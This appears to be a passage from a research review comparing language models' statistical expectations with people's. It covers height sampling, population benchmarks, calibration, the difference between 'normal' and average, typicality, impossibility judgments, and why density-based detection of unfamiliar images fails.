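For Llama 3.3, the KL divergence is 2 nats in one direction and 66 in the other. Someone who expected the target distribution would not be very surprised by Llama 3.3's heights, which are all ordinary under the target, but someone who expected Llama 3.3's heights would be extremely surprised by the target's. For example, a height of 159 cm is one standard deviation below the target's mean but 15 standard deviations below Llama 3.3's. The figure of 66 depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, because it comes almost entirely from heights that the model hardly ever gave.

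The KS statistics provide a check on that assumption. A smooth bell curve with DeepSeek-V3.2's mean and standard deviation would have a KS statistic of about 0.21 against the target, well below the measured 0.37. The model's heights probably cluster at a few values, so the calculated chance of 0.04% is only a rough estimate.

Because the prompt supplied the distribution of heights, these numbers don't show how tall the models expect people to be. The prompt also told the models to draw height independently of sex, so making men taller than women would have violated the instructions. Llama 4 described women in 97% of its answers and gave an average height of 172.5 cm, although the average American woman is 161.2 cm tall. Its average would be 11.3 cm too high as an estimate of women's height, but it is only 3.5 cm above the 169 cm that the prompt specified.

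The other attributes don't explain the narrow spread either. When Zhao and colleagues asked five of the models for height alone, still with the distribution in the prompt, the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 6.7 cm. A researcher could test expectations instead by removing the distribution from the prompt, asking both models and adults what share of people are taller than 190 cm, and comparing the answers with a survey.

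### How much models know about populations

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* asks models about real populations without giving them the answers. It uses ten American datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use and arrests. 75 of its 169 tasks are about how one characteristic depends on another, such as how drug use depends on age. The other 94 are yes-or-no questions about people with two to five stated characteristics.

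The benchmark reads each distribution in two ways. In one, the prompt asks about a single person, for example whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and the researchers read the token probabilities of the answers, averaged over different orders of the options. In the other, the prompt asks for the probability itself and offers 22 choices from 0% to 100%. The score compares the model's error with the error of an ignorant guesser:

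score = 100 × (1 − model's error / guesser's error), or 0 if this is negative

The error is the summed absolute difference between the probabilities, averaged over the groups in the population. The guesser gives every answer the same probability. On the 94 yes-or-no tasks, it can instead give the more common answer a probability of 1 if that produces a lower error.

| | Best average score, 75 simpler tasks | Best average score, 94 harder tasks |
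|---|---|---|
| Question about one person | 22 | 17 |
| Question about the probability | 41 | 33 |

The difference between the rows fits the finding of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. The question about one person, like the question about the biased coin, calls for a guess, so the low scores in the first row are weak evidence of ignorance.

The second row is more informative, but the scores are still poor. On 63 of the harder tasks, a guesser who knew the true overall percentage and gave it for every group would score 46. Measured against this guesser, all the models would score close to 0, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. Access to the web didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored 0.

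That guesser sets a demanding standard, because the overall percentage is something a model has to know. Suppose that 5% of one group and 25% of another, equally large group have diabetes. Someone who guesses 15% for both groups scores 33. Someone who guesses 15% for the first and 35% for the second also scores 33, despite knowing exactly how much the groups differ. A low score could come from not knowing the overall level or from not knowing the differences between groups, so a comparison with people should measure the two separately.

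In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for a best estimate and how sure they were of it. The models answered with a bell curve or another standard probability curve. The researchers calculated the 178 statistics to be estimated from data on health, salaries and company funding. Most described randomly chosen groups, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes who take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. Such figures are unlikely to have been published, so a model has to work them out from related knowledge.

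OpenEstimate's prompts specify that the curve should express uncertainty about the population figure, not variation between individuals. Someone might be confident that American men's average height is between 174 and 176 cm and still expect many men to be shorter than 165 cm. OpenEstimate measures only how sure the model is of the population figure, so its results can't be compared with how much people expect individuals to vary.

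To put errors in different units on one scale, Renda and colleagues compared each model's estimate with one based on a few random members of the group. For men's heights, the average of five random men would typically be off by about 2.5 cm. The table shows how often o4-mini came closer to the truth than the sample did:

| Subject | Against 5 members | Against 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% |
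| Company funding | 51% | 51% |
| Salaries | 37% | 9% |

Across the six models, the estimates were judged to be worth about as much as a sample of five. The subjects aren't directly comparable, because five members are a better guide when the members of a group resemble one another. Company funding varies enormously, which may be why samples of 30 companies were no harder to beat than samples of five. The estimates still contained useful information, since combining o4-mini's estimate with five members of the group gave a better result than the five members alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects. However, a model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

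Newer models remain overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions about personality, health and jobs to 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each answer included an interval that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time, but the intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Larger models were more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently improve results.

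The models tended to underestimate percentages from an American health survey. Their median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Unanswered questions can also distort the results. DeepSeek-Reasoner had a median error of 5.9% at its lowest reasoning setting, but it gave a valid answer to only 11% of the questions. At its highest setting, it answered them all and had a median error of 24.2%.

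These three projects compare models with the facts but not with people. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares them with both. Human annotators guessed how other groups had answered questions, and their guesses had an average total variation distance of 0.250 from the real answers. GPT-4 was closer, at 0.204, when it stated the percentages. The paper treats this as an unimpressive result, because people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the opposing party.

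The two distances also don't determine how closely GPT-4 resembled the annotators. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of their distances from a third, and at least the difference between those distances. GPT-4's average distance from the annotators could therefore have been anywhere from 0.046 to 0.454, and only a direct comparison would narrow that range.

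### Deciding whether a difference is real

Any two sets of answers will differ somewhat. A researcher can use the following procedure to decide whether a difference between a model and people, or between either and the facts, deserves attention.

1. Decide in advance what size of difference would matter. For adult height, this might be 2 cm in the average, a quarter of the standard deviation, or a factor of two in the chance of being taller than 190 cm. A significance test can't make this decision. With 1,000 answers on each side, a KS statistic above about 0.073 is significant at the 1% level. With 100,000 on each side, a shift of little more than a millimetre in the average would be significant. With only 100, the test would usually miss a shift of 2 cm, so a non-significant result from a small sample doesn't show agreement.

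2. Work out how large a difference chance could produce. Pool the two sets of answers, divide them at random into groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance between the groups. Repeat this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Keep all the answers from one person together, and all the answers to one wording of the prompt, because they tend to resemble each other. The facts usually come from a sample as well. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* allows for this by repeatedly drawing new samples from each dataset, and it gives full marks to a model that can't be statistically distinguished from the data.

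3. Measure how much people disagree with one another. Calculate the same distance between groups of people, such as older and younger adults or volunteers from two countries. If those groups are 2 cm apart and the model is 1.5 cm from the average of them all, the model's difference may be statistically real, but it is no larger than the differences among people. It would be misleading to call such a model unlike humans.

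4. Repeat the comparison with several wordings, and report the range of results. Stable results don't prove that the model is accurate. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found that a model's errors were as strongly correlated across paraphrases of a prompt as across repeats of the same prompt. Ten wordings are therefore not like ten independent experts, and averaging them may leave most of the error in place.

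5. Check the centre, the spread and the tails separately. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) in which models came close to the average answers in opinion surveys but missed much of the variation between people. The centre needs the fewest answers and the tails need the most. If the true chance of 190 cm or more is 1.8%, there is about a one in six chance that 100 perfectly drawn heights will include nobody that tall. With 1,000, one would expect about 18 such people, give or take 4. Where token probabilities are available, they are a better way to measure the model's tails. For people, it is easier to ask directly how many adults in 1,000 are taller than 190 cm, and then the model should get that question too.

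## Separating what is typical from what is ideal

Someone can believe that people watch four hours of television a day on average and still call three hours normal. Yet researchers who want to know what someone expects often ask what is normal or typical, as if those words meant the average. If they ask volunteers what is normal and ask a model for the average, the answers may differ even when the volunteers and the model expect the same thing.

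### What people mean by "normal"

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) randomly split 92 online volunteers into three groups and asked them about 20 quantities, such as sugary drinks per week, lies per week and books per year. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the third gave the normal amount. For daily television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance.

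With the same mean answers, Bear and Knobe (2015), in *Folk Judgments of Normality*, treated the normal amount as a weighted mixture:

N = bI + (1 − b)A

Here A is the average, I is the ideal, N is the normal amount, and b is the weight of the ideal. If b is 0, "normal" means "average". Across the 20 quantities, the 95% confidence interval for b was 0.18 to 0.39. For television alone, b is (4.00 − 3.03)/(4.00 − 2.34) = 0.58, so the ideal has more weight in the television example than it does overall.

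Some of this could be because people take "normal" to mean the median. For example, most people tell few lies and a few people tell a great many, so the median number of lies is below the average. The ideal was also below the average for 16 of the 20 quantities, so answering with the median would look like a shift towards the ideal. The ideal was above the average for the other four, and the normal amount was above the average for only two of those, exercise and vegetables.

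Another of Bear and Knobe's experiments avoids this problem by setting the ideal at random. About 300 people saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", for a second each. Each picture came with a letter grade for how well that stagnar worked, and the best length varied from person to person. People then moved a slider until the stagnar on the screen looked normal or, in a control group, average. The lengths they called normal shifted towards the best length, while the lengths they called average shifted slightly away from it. The average and the ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in the "normal" lengths, but the experiment shows that the ideal itself affects what people call normal.

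The meaning of "large" also varies. Bear and Knobe estimated the amount of television that people consider neither small nor large. It was 3.83 hours in the 2017 paper, where people judged amounts centred on the average, and 3.15 hours in the 2015 paper, where half the amounts lay between the average and the ideal. The choice of examples probably accounts for much of that gap, so a model and a group of volunteers should judge the same range of amounts.

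Statisticians sometimes call it "normalizing" data when they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe argue that the everyday idea of normality includes judgments about what is good, so it is not a rough version of this calculation.

### Whether models lean towards the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, propose that language models behave similarly when they pick one answer from many. On their theory, the answer depends partly on what is statistically likely and partly on an ideal that the model has learned. They asked GPT-4 three questions about each quantity, in separate conversations. For television, one question asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, one asked for the ideal number, and one simply asked how many hours a person watches. Write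 S for the answer to the last question. The shift is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where the sign is 1 if A is greater than I and −1 if it is smaller. The shift is positive when the answer lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between A and I gives the same quantity as b in Bear and Knobe's formula, which is 0 for an answer equal to the average and 1 for an answer equal to the ideal.

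The first version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), worded the last question differently. It followed Bear and colleagues' (2020) study of people and asked for the first number that came to mind. GPT-4's answers were on the ideal side for 24 of 36 quantities, which is unlikely by chance (p = 0.033). But many of the answers can't be expectations. GPT-4 put the average at 2,400 calories a day and the ideal at 2,000, yet its first number was 3.7. For daily phone checks, it gave an average of 79 and a first number of 3.6. In a run at temperature 0, all 40 of its first numbers were between 2 and 4.

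A program that answered 3 to every question would have put 26 of 36 answers on the ideal side, more than GPT-4 did. Most of the quantities are things people want less of, such as lies and parking tickets, so almost any small number counts as a shift towards the ideal. The result is therefore not evidence of what GPT-4 expects. People had no trouble giving larger numbers where appropriate, and their first numbers for calories averaged 1,859.

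Later versions replaced the question with the plainer one about how many hours a person watches, and extended the test to 500 quantities in ten fields. Leaving out those where a prompt failed or where the average equalled the ideal, Sivaprasad and colleagues found GPT-4's answers on the ideal side for 304 of 444 quantities, or 68%. They also tested several models before and after post-training:

| Model | Answers on the ideal side, base version | Answers on the ideal side, post-trained version |
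|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Only the lowest figure, 53.9%, could easily be due to chance. Post-training increased the share in every pair, but in most pairs the base model already had the larger part of the lean.

The comparison with people still uses the first numbers from before the repair, including the 3.7 calories. The correlation between GPT-4's shifts and people's was −0.02, and Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the model's values don't match human ones. Answers that stay around 3 whatever the question can't support that conclusion. Dividing by the distance between A and I also produces very large shifts when they are nearly equal. GPT-4 put the average number of car washes per year at 12.02 and the ideal at 12.00, so its first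 number, 3.34, has a shift of 434 on a scale where 1 means a complete move to the ideal.

The 68% figure is harder to dismiss, though it has the same weakness as the original television study. Many of the quantities, like tax evasion, are both undesirable and skewed, so a model that answered with the median would be on the ideal side of the average even if it didn't favour the ideal. Researchers can check for this by separately examining quantities whose ideal is above the average. The human answers from 2020 do well on this check, because people's first numbers were above the average for six of the seven such quantities.

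Reporting bias could also make base models lean towards the ideal. Much of what people write about sleep or exercise is advice, so recommended amounts may appear in text more often than people achieve them. A model that learned those frequencies correctly would lean towards the ideal even without a separate tendency to prefer good outcomes. Sivaprasad and colleagues list the origin of the ideals as an open question in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), their summary of the work.

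Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", gets round both difficulties. They gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10 in the first version of the paper and 15 in the latest. Each number had a grade from A+ to D−. In one condition, doctors recommended glubbing and longer hours got better grades. In another, doctors warned against it and shorter hours got better grades. GPT-4 then reported the average or picked a number, 100 times in each condition:

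| Condition | Mean of the reported averages | Mean of the numbers picked |
|---|---|---|
| More is better | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Less is better | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Neither | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the correct average every time, but the numbers it picked were skewed towards the better grades. This is good evidence that information about value can change a model's answer without changing the average it reports. However, picking a number is not quite the same as predicting one, and when the prompt asked for one person's hours and told GPT-4 to follow the distribution, its picks were only about two hours below the reported average when less was better and about three hours above it when more was better. The direction also varied between models. Mixtral 8x7B picked higher numbers than its reported average even when less glubbing was better (46.86 against 45.17).

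Sivaprasad and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to play a doctor and estimate how many weeks a patient would need to recover. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its estimate was shifted from the average it gave separately toward the ideal, which usually meant a shorter recovery. Such shifts would matter in a hospital, but several were no bigger than the difference between an average of 12.5 weeks and an estimate of 12, which could be rounding.

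### Typical examples of a kind

Psychologists use "typicality" to mean how good an example of its category an object is. A robin and a penguin are both birds, but people judge the robin a better example. To measure typicality, researchers ask people to rate how good an example of a category each item is, then average the ratings.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three classic sets of ratings from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, and a dress as more typical clothing than a sticking plaster. The atypical "birds" include a bat, which is not a bird. A low rating can therefore mean either that an item is an odd member of the category or that it doesn't belong, so it helps to ask about membership separately, as one of the three studies did.

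A typical example need not be a common one. Chickens far outnumber robins, but few people would choose a chicken as their best example of a bird. Ideals also affect what people consider typical. Bear and Knobe wrote descriptions of six members of each of eight categories, including dogs, hospitals and grandmothers. Different volunteers rated how average each member was, how ideal it was, and how typical it was, meaning how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example. The averageness ratings explained half of the variation in typicality, and adding the idealness ratings raised this to 87%. The most average grandmother was a 70-year-old who bakes, reads and loves her grandchildren but is sometimes grumpy. People considered a sweeter grandmother, who knits and tells stories, less average but more typical.

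When Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same descriptions, it went further with at least one pair of teachers:

| GPT-4's rating, up to 7 | Competent but boring teacher | Inspiring teacher who raises everyone's test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Ideal | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Typical (mean of three questions) | 3.8 | 6.7 |

In Bear and Knobe's data, a teacher's typicality rose by 0.64 points for each point on the "average" scale and by 0.42 for each point on the "ideal" scale. By that rule, the two teachers in the table should be about equally typical, but GPT-4 rated the inspiring one almost three points more typical. Anyone who used GPT-4's typicality ratings to judge what teachers they are likely to meet would be badly misled.

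Studies comparing typicality in people and models get different results depending on what they measure. Shani and colleagues calculated typicality scores from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. They tested more than 40 models, including the text part of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. For most models, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, although the same embeddings sorted items into categories much better than chance. Because these embeddings represent single words at the model's input, the low correlations don't show what the model would answer or which sentences it would assign a high probability.

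Sentence probabilities are closer to the learned distribution. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) took the examples that people named most and least readily for categories in Italian, and put each into a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y". A model succeeded if it gave lower perplexity (a measure that rises with the average surprisal per token) to the sentence with the more readily named example. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was almost 20% higher when the two examples differed a lot in how readily people named them than when they differed little. One weakness is that a common word makes any sentence more probable, even if it names a poor example. Measuring only the surprisal of the category name, given the example, would remove much of that effect.

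Direct questions can separate what is typical from what is frequent. People accept the statement "Ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do. Most cars have radios, but a radio is hardly part of what makes something a car. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) therefore asks models separately how likely a member of a category is to have a feature and whether the feature is characteristic of the category. On the first question, individual models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85, so one model's result shouldn't be taken to represent language models in general.

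Other researchers define typicality by likelihood. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), people and models rate how likely one event is to follow from another, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and events rated likely count as typical. This is a sensible way to study expectations about events, but agreement on such a scale isn't comparable with agreement about whether a robin is a good example of a bird.

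A model can also give very typical answers with almost no variety. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the words that people and models associate with 490 cue words. People gave an average of 38.4 different responses to a cue, while Mistral gave 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4. In general, the models with the least variety gave the associations most typical of people. Raising the temperature usually increased variety but made the answers less typical. A high typicality score therefore can't replace a comparison of the full range of answers and how often each one occurs.

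### Asking for the three separately

The figures for daily television show what happens when the questions are mixed. All are in hours:

| Question | People, 2017 study | People, 2020 study | GPT-4, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.00 | 3.38 | 3.36 |
| Ideal | 2.34 | 1.63 | 1.85 |
| Normal | 3.03 | – | – |
| First number to come to mind | – | 2.87 | 3.25 |

GPT-4's average is 0.64 hours below the 2017 group's average and almost exactly equal to the 2020 group's. The two groups differed from each other by 0.62 hours, so these comparisons give no good reason to call GPT-4 unusual. Only like-for-like comparisons such as these are informative. GPT-4's average is also 0.33 hours above the amount that people called normal in 2017, but it would be careless to conclude from this that GPT-4 expects people to watch more television than people expect. GPT-4's first number looks reasonable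 here only because television is one of the few quantities with an answer near 3.

A better test would go like this:

1. Ask separate groups of people for the average, the ideal and the typical amount, and ask the model the same questions in separate conversations. Specify whether "average" means the mean or the median. To learn about the spread, also ask how many people in 100 are above certain amounts.
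2. Use as many quantities with an ideal above the average as below it, and add some that nobody has a view about, such as the number of letters in a surname.
3. Look at the raw answers before calculating any shifts, and work out how a program that always gave the same number would score.
4. Compare the model's average with people's average, its ideal with their ideal, and its typical amount with theirs. Only the average and the spread should be compared with the facts.
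5. Estimate the weight of the ideal from all the quantities together, because the estimate for a single quantity becomes meaningless when its average and ideal nearly coincide.
6. Repeat the test with an invented quantity, such as glubbing, and choose at random which amounts are good.

For objects, the same test requires rating each item on how often people come across it, how good an example it is, and how desirable it is. Pictures from an image generator can be rated the same way. A watch showing ten past ten might score low on how often people come across it but high on the other two.

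If people and a model agree about the average but not about what is normal, they may have different ideals or give the ideal a different weight. GPT-4's ideals were often stricter than people's. It gave 0% as the ideal percentage of high-school students who drink under age, while people's answers averaged 13.7%. Suppose that both estimate that 33% of students actually drink and give the ideal a weight of 0.3. People would then call 27% normal, and the model would call 23% normal.

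## Telling the unlikely from the impossible

People distinguish the unlikely from the impossible. They think a man 210 cm tall is unlikely and a man 21 metres tall is impossible, and they would react quite differently to reports of the two. A comparison of people and models therefore needs a way to test whether a model makes this distinction too. A low probability in the model's learned distribution is poor evidence that it does, even if we take that distribution to be the model's notion of reality.

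### Sentences about things that cannot happen

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared sentences that differ in a single word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A doctor is the typical discoverer. A patient or a guest would be unusual but possible, while medication and stamps can't discover anything. "Patient" and "medication" are also more closely related to the rest of the sentence than "guest" and "stamp" are.

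A model passes on a pair if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among 40 base models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 154 English pairs of each type:

| Possible word | Impossible word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and related ("doctor") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 95.5–100% |
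| Typical and related ("doctor") | Related ("medication") | 85.8–98.1% |
| Unusual but related ("patient") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 87.1–98.7% |
| Unusual but related ("patient") | Related ("medication") | 69.0–79.4% |
| Unusual and unrelated ("guest") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 68.4–84.5% |
| Unusual and unrelated ("guest") | Related ("medication") | 16.8–42.6% |

In the last row, every model did worse than chance. Llama 3.1 8B chose the possible sentence in 31.0% of the pairs and Gemma 2 9B in only 16.8%. But when both words were related, or neither was, every model chose the possible sentence more often than not. The models are sensitive to impossibility, but a word that fits the subject can outweigh it. On 57 Mandarin pairs of the hardest type, 25 models scored between 22.4% and 50.0%.

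More training didn't help with the hardest pairs. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Before training, the version with 6.9 billion parameters got 46% of the hardest pairs right, which is close to chance, and after training it got 28%. Its score on the easiest pairs rose from 42% to 99%.

The effect of relatedness remained when Michaelov and colleagues controlled for how common each word is and how plausible people found each sentence. But they tested only one kind of impossible event, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. The Pythia results are a reason to doubt that size alone would fix the problem, but they can't show how the largest current models behave.

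Related words usually do come next, so preferring them lowers a model's surprisal on its training data and is not simply a mistake. People do something similar as they read. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues (2012) that used a story about visiting an art museum, where the narrator gets in "after waiting in a long". Readers expect "line". They are equally unlikely to suggest "painting" or "toothbrush", but while reading they anticipate "painting" more strongly. A model's surprisal might therefore resemble people's word-by-word expectations and still differ from their judgments about what can happen.

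### Where people draw the line

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) studied those judgments directly. They wrote 70 sets of short descriptions and had 149 Americans sort the descriptions into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. A group of 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider scored from 0 to 100.

| Intended category | Example | Sorted as intended | Average likelihood rating |
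|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Baking a cake inside an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Baking a cake inside an air fryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Baking a cake inside a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Baking a cake inside a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

Most of the disagreement was about how improbable or how absurd an event was. People called 36% of the improbable events probable and 24% of the impossible ones nonsense. Disagreement about whether an event was possible was less common. People called 7% of the improbable events impossible and 12% of the impossible ones improbable.

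The likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, although people sorted the same events into different categories. Hu and colleagues conclude that people don't categorize events simply by how likely they seem. This is persuasive, but a slider from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" could hardly reveal a difference between one chance in a million and one in a trillion.

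Hu and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the same endings in five language models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable, so impossible events got lower probabilities than improbable ones on average. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate these categories, so the models had learned more than which words occur together. But individual events varied widely, so the averages don't provide a cut-off below which a model treats an event as impossible. Unlike the hardest pairs in the other experiment, these sentences weren't designed to compare a related but impossible word with an unrelated but possible one.

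Children and models both have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones. Young children tend to call improbable events impossible, and learn the difference as they grow up. Hu and colleagues followed the model OLMo-7B through training and found that it separated improbable from impossible events later than it separated the other neighbouring categories.

### What sentence probability hides

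A model might represent impossibility internally even if its sentence probabilities obscure it. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a representation. The researchers gave a model pairs of sentences like the oven and freezer example, recorded its activations at each sentence's final full stop, and averaged the differences in activations across pairs. This average gives a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

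They found the directions using the sentences from *Shades of Zero* and tested them on three other collections, including the source of Michaelov and colleagues' English pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability for every pair of categories. They also worked when an impossible sentence contained a related word and a possible one didn't, a case where sentence probability was systematically misleading. Results were mixed in smaller models.

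Lepori and colleagues then used the activations of Gemma 2 9B to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For each prediction, they fitted a formula to people's answers about the other events. These are some of the examples they give:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said it was possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
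| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The last column hardly changes between 5 hours and 5 years, while the predictions from activations fall much as people's answers do. The formula for activations used three numbers, and the one for sentence probability used only one. This difference doesn't explain the whole advantage, because three random directions, or the three directions along which activations vary most, also did worse.

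This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that it does. When they added the direction for impossible events to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the model completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "video game" instead of "spoon". But they compared this only with the unmodified model, and adding an arbitrary direction might also produce odd sentences.

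### Why ordinary things are so improbable

Some of the difficulty would remain even if a model's probabilities were perfect, because a text's probability falls as it gets longer. A true and unremarkable paragraph of 250 tokens, with an average surprisal of 4 bits per token, has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A short sentence about a brake that hands out parking tickets is far more probable, even though it describes something impossible.

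Comparing only items of the same length doesn't solve the problem. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the example of a slightly biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, and together they have a probability of 8%. Someone who tossed 100 heads would rightly suspect that something was wrong with the coin.

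The same thing happens with continuous quantities. If we describe people by 1,000 independent traits, each measured in standard deviations from the average and following a bell curve, the combined distribution is a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. Its density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre, which represents someone who is exactly average in all 1,000 traits.

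Nobody is like that. Each squared trait averages 1, so a person's squared distance from the centre averages 1,000, and the distance itself is about √1000, or 31.6. About 95% of people lie between 30.2 and 33.0. The density there is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷. People lie there anyway because there is so much more room. The volume of a thin shell grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, so the probability of being at distance r is proportional to

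r⁹⁹⁹ × exp(−r²/2)

which is largest at r = √999, again about 31.6. A small image has thousands of colour values, and although these aren't independent, the same conflict between density and volume arises.

Information theorists call a long sequence typical if its surprisal per item is close to the entropy. (This is unrelated to the typicality ratings that psychologists collect.) The biased coin has an entropy of 0.97 bits per toss. A sequence with 60% heads has that surprisal per toss, but a sequence of all heads has only 0.74 bits per toss, so it isn't typical. As sequences get longer, the probability that a sequence is typical approaches 1.

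### How a change of scale reverses the order

Another problem with density, even in one dimension, is that the order of heights from most to least dense can change if we switch to a scale that stretches some parts more than others. Switching from centimetres to inches keeps the order the same because it multiplies every density by the same number.

Suppose that waiting times at a help desk follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, so the density at x hours is e⁻ˣ. It is 0.90 at 0.1 hours and 0.37 at 1 hour, which makes the short wait look more likely. Now measure the same waits on a logarithmic scale, with y = ln x. The rule for converting a density is

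density of y = density of x × |dx/dy|

and here dx/dy = x, so the new density is x × e⁻ˣ. That is 0.09 at 0.1 hours and 0.37 at 1 hour, so now the long wait looks more likely.

Both figures are correct, because which value is more likely depends on the intervals being compared. The first scale compares intervals of equal length, and a wait of 0.10 to 0.11 hours is more probable than one of 1.00 to 1.01 hours (0.9% against 0.4%). The second compares intervals of equal ratio, and a wait of 1.0 to 1.1 hours is more probable than one of 0.10 to 0.11 hours (3.5% against 0.9%). The probability of any given interval is the same on both scales.

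Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, one can redescribe the data without losing any information so that every point has whatever density one likes. One can even make an ordinary point and a strange one exchange densities while the overall distribution stays the same. An image file has no uniquely correct scale, because its numbers depend on the camera's sensor and on later processing.

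The same problem can arise with categories, where there are no densities. In a simplified version of one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, 1,000 of every 1,001 pixels in a picture are spread evenly over 1,000 nearly black colours, and the remaining pixel is white. Each colour, including white, has a probability of 1/1,001, although anyone looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels. White is less probable than black only if all the dark shades are counted together as "black". The same happens with sentences when one event, like one height, can be worded in many ways.

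### Images that models had never seen

Researchers ran into these problems when they tried to use generative models to recognise unfamiliar images. They planned to train a model on one kind of picture and reject any image that the model gave a low likelihood, which for images usually means a low probability density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the plan could fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers had much lower surprisal than the kind of picture the model was trained on. They averaged 2.389 bits per colour value, compared with 3.464 for new photographs from CIFAR-10. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per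 picture.

The same happened with two other types of model and several other pairs of image collections. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers didn't rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) links the failure to unfamiliar images that are simpler than the familiar ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the models had made a mistake. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) reports that the densest handwritten digits are 1s, and that the densest aeroplane pictures have a plain blue background and a tiny aeroplane. It argues that the result for digits is correct, because handwritten 1s resemble one another closely and so crowd into a small region. Le Lan and Dinh's proof likewise implies that better training couldn't make the method reliable. They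 mention a paper that attributes the problem to errors in the models, and say it differs from them because it assumes that the two kinds of picture don't overlap at all. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero.

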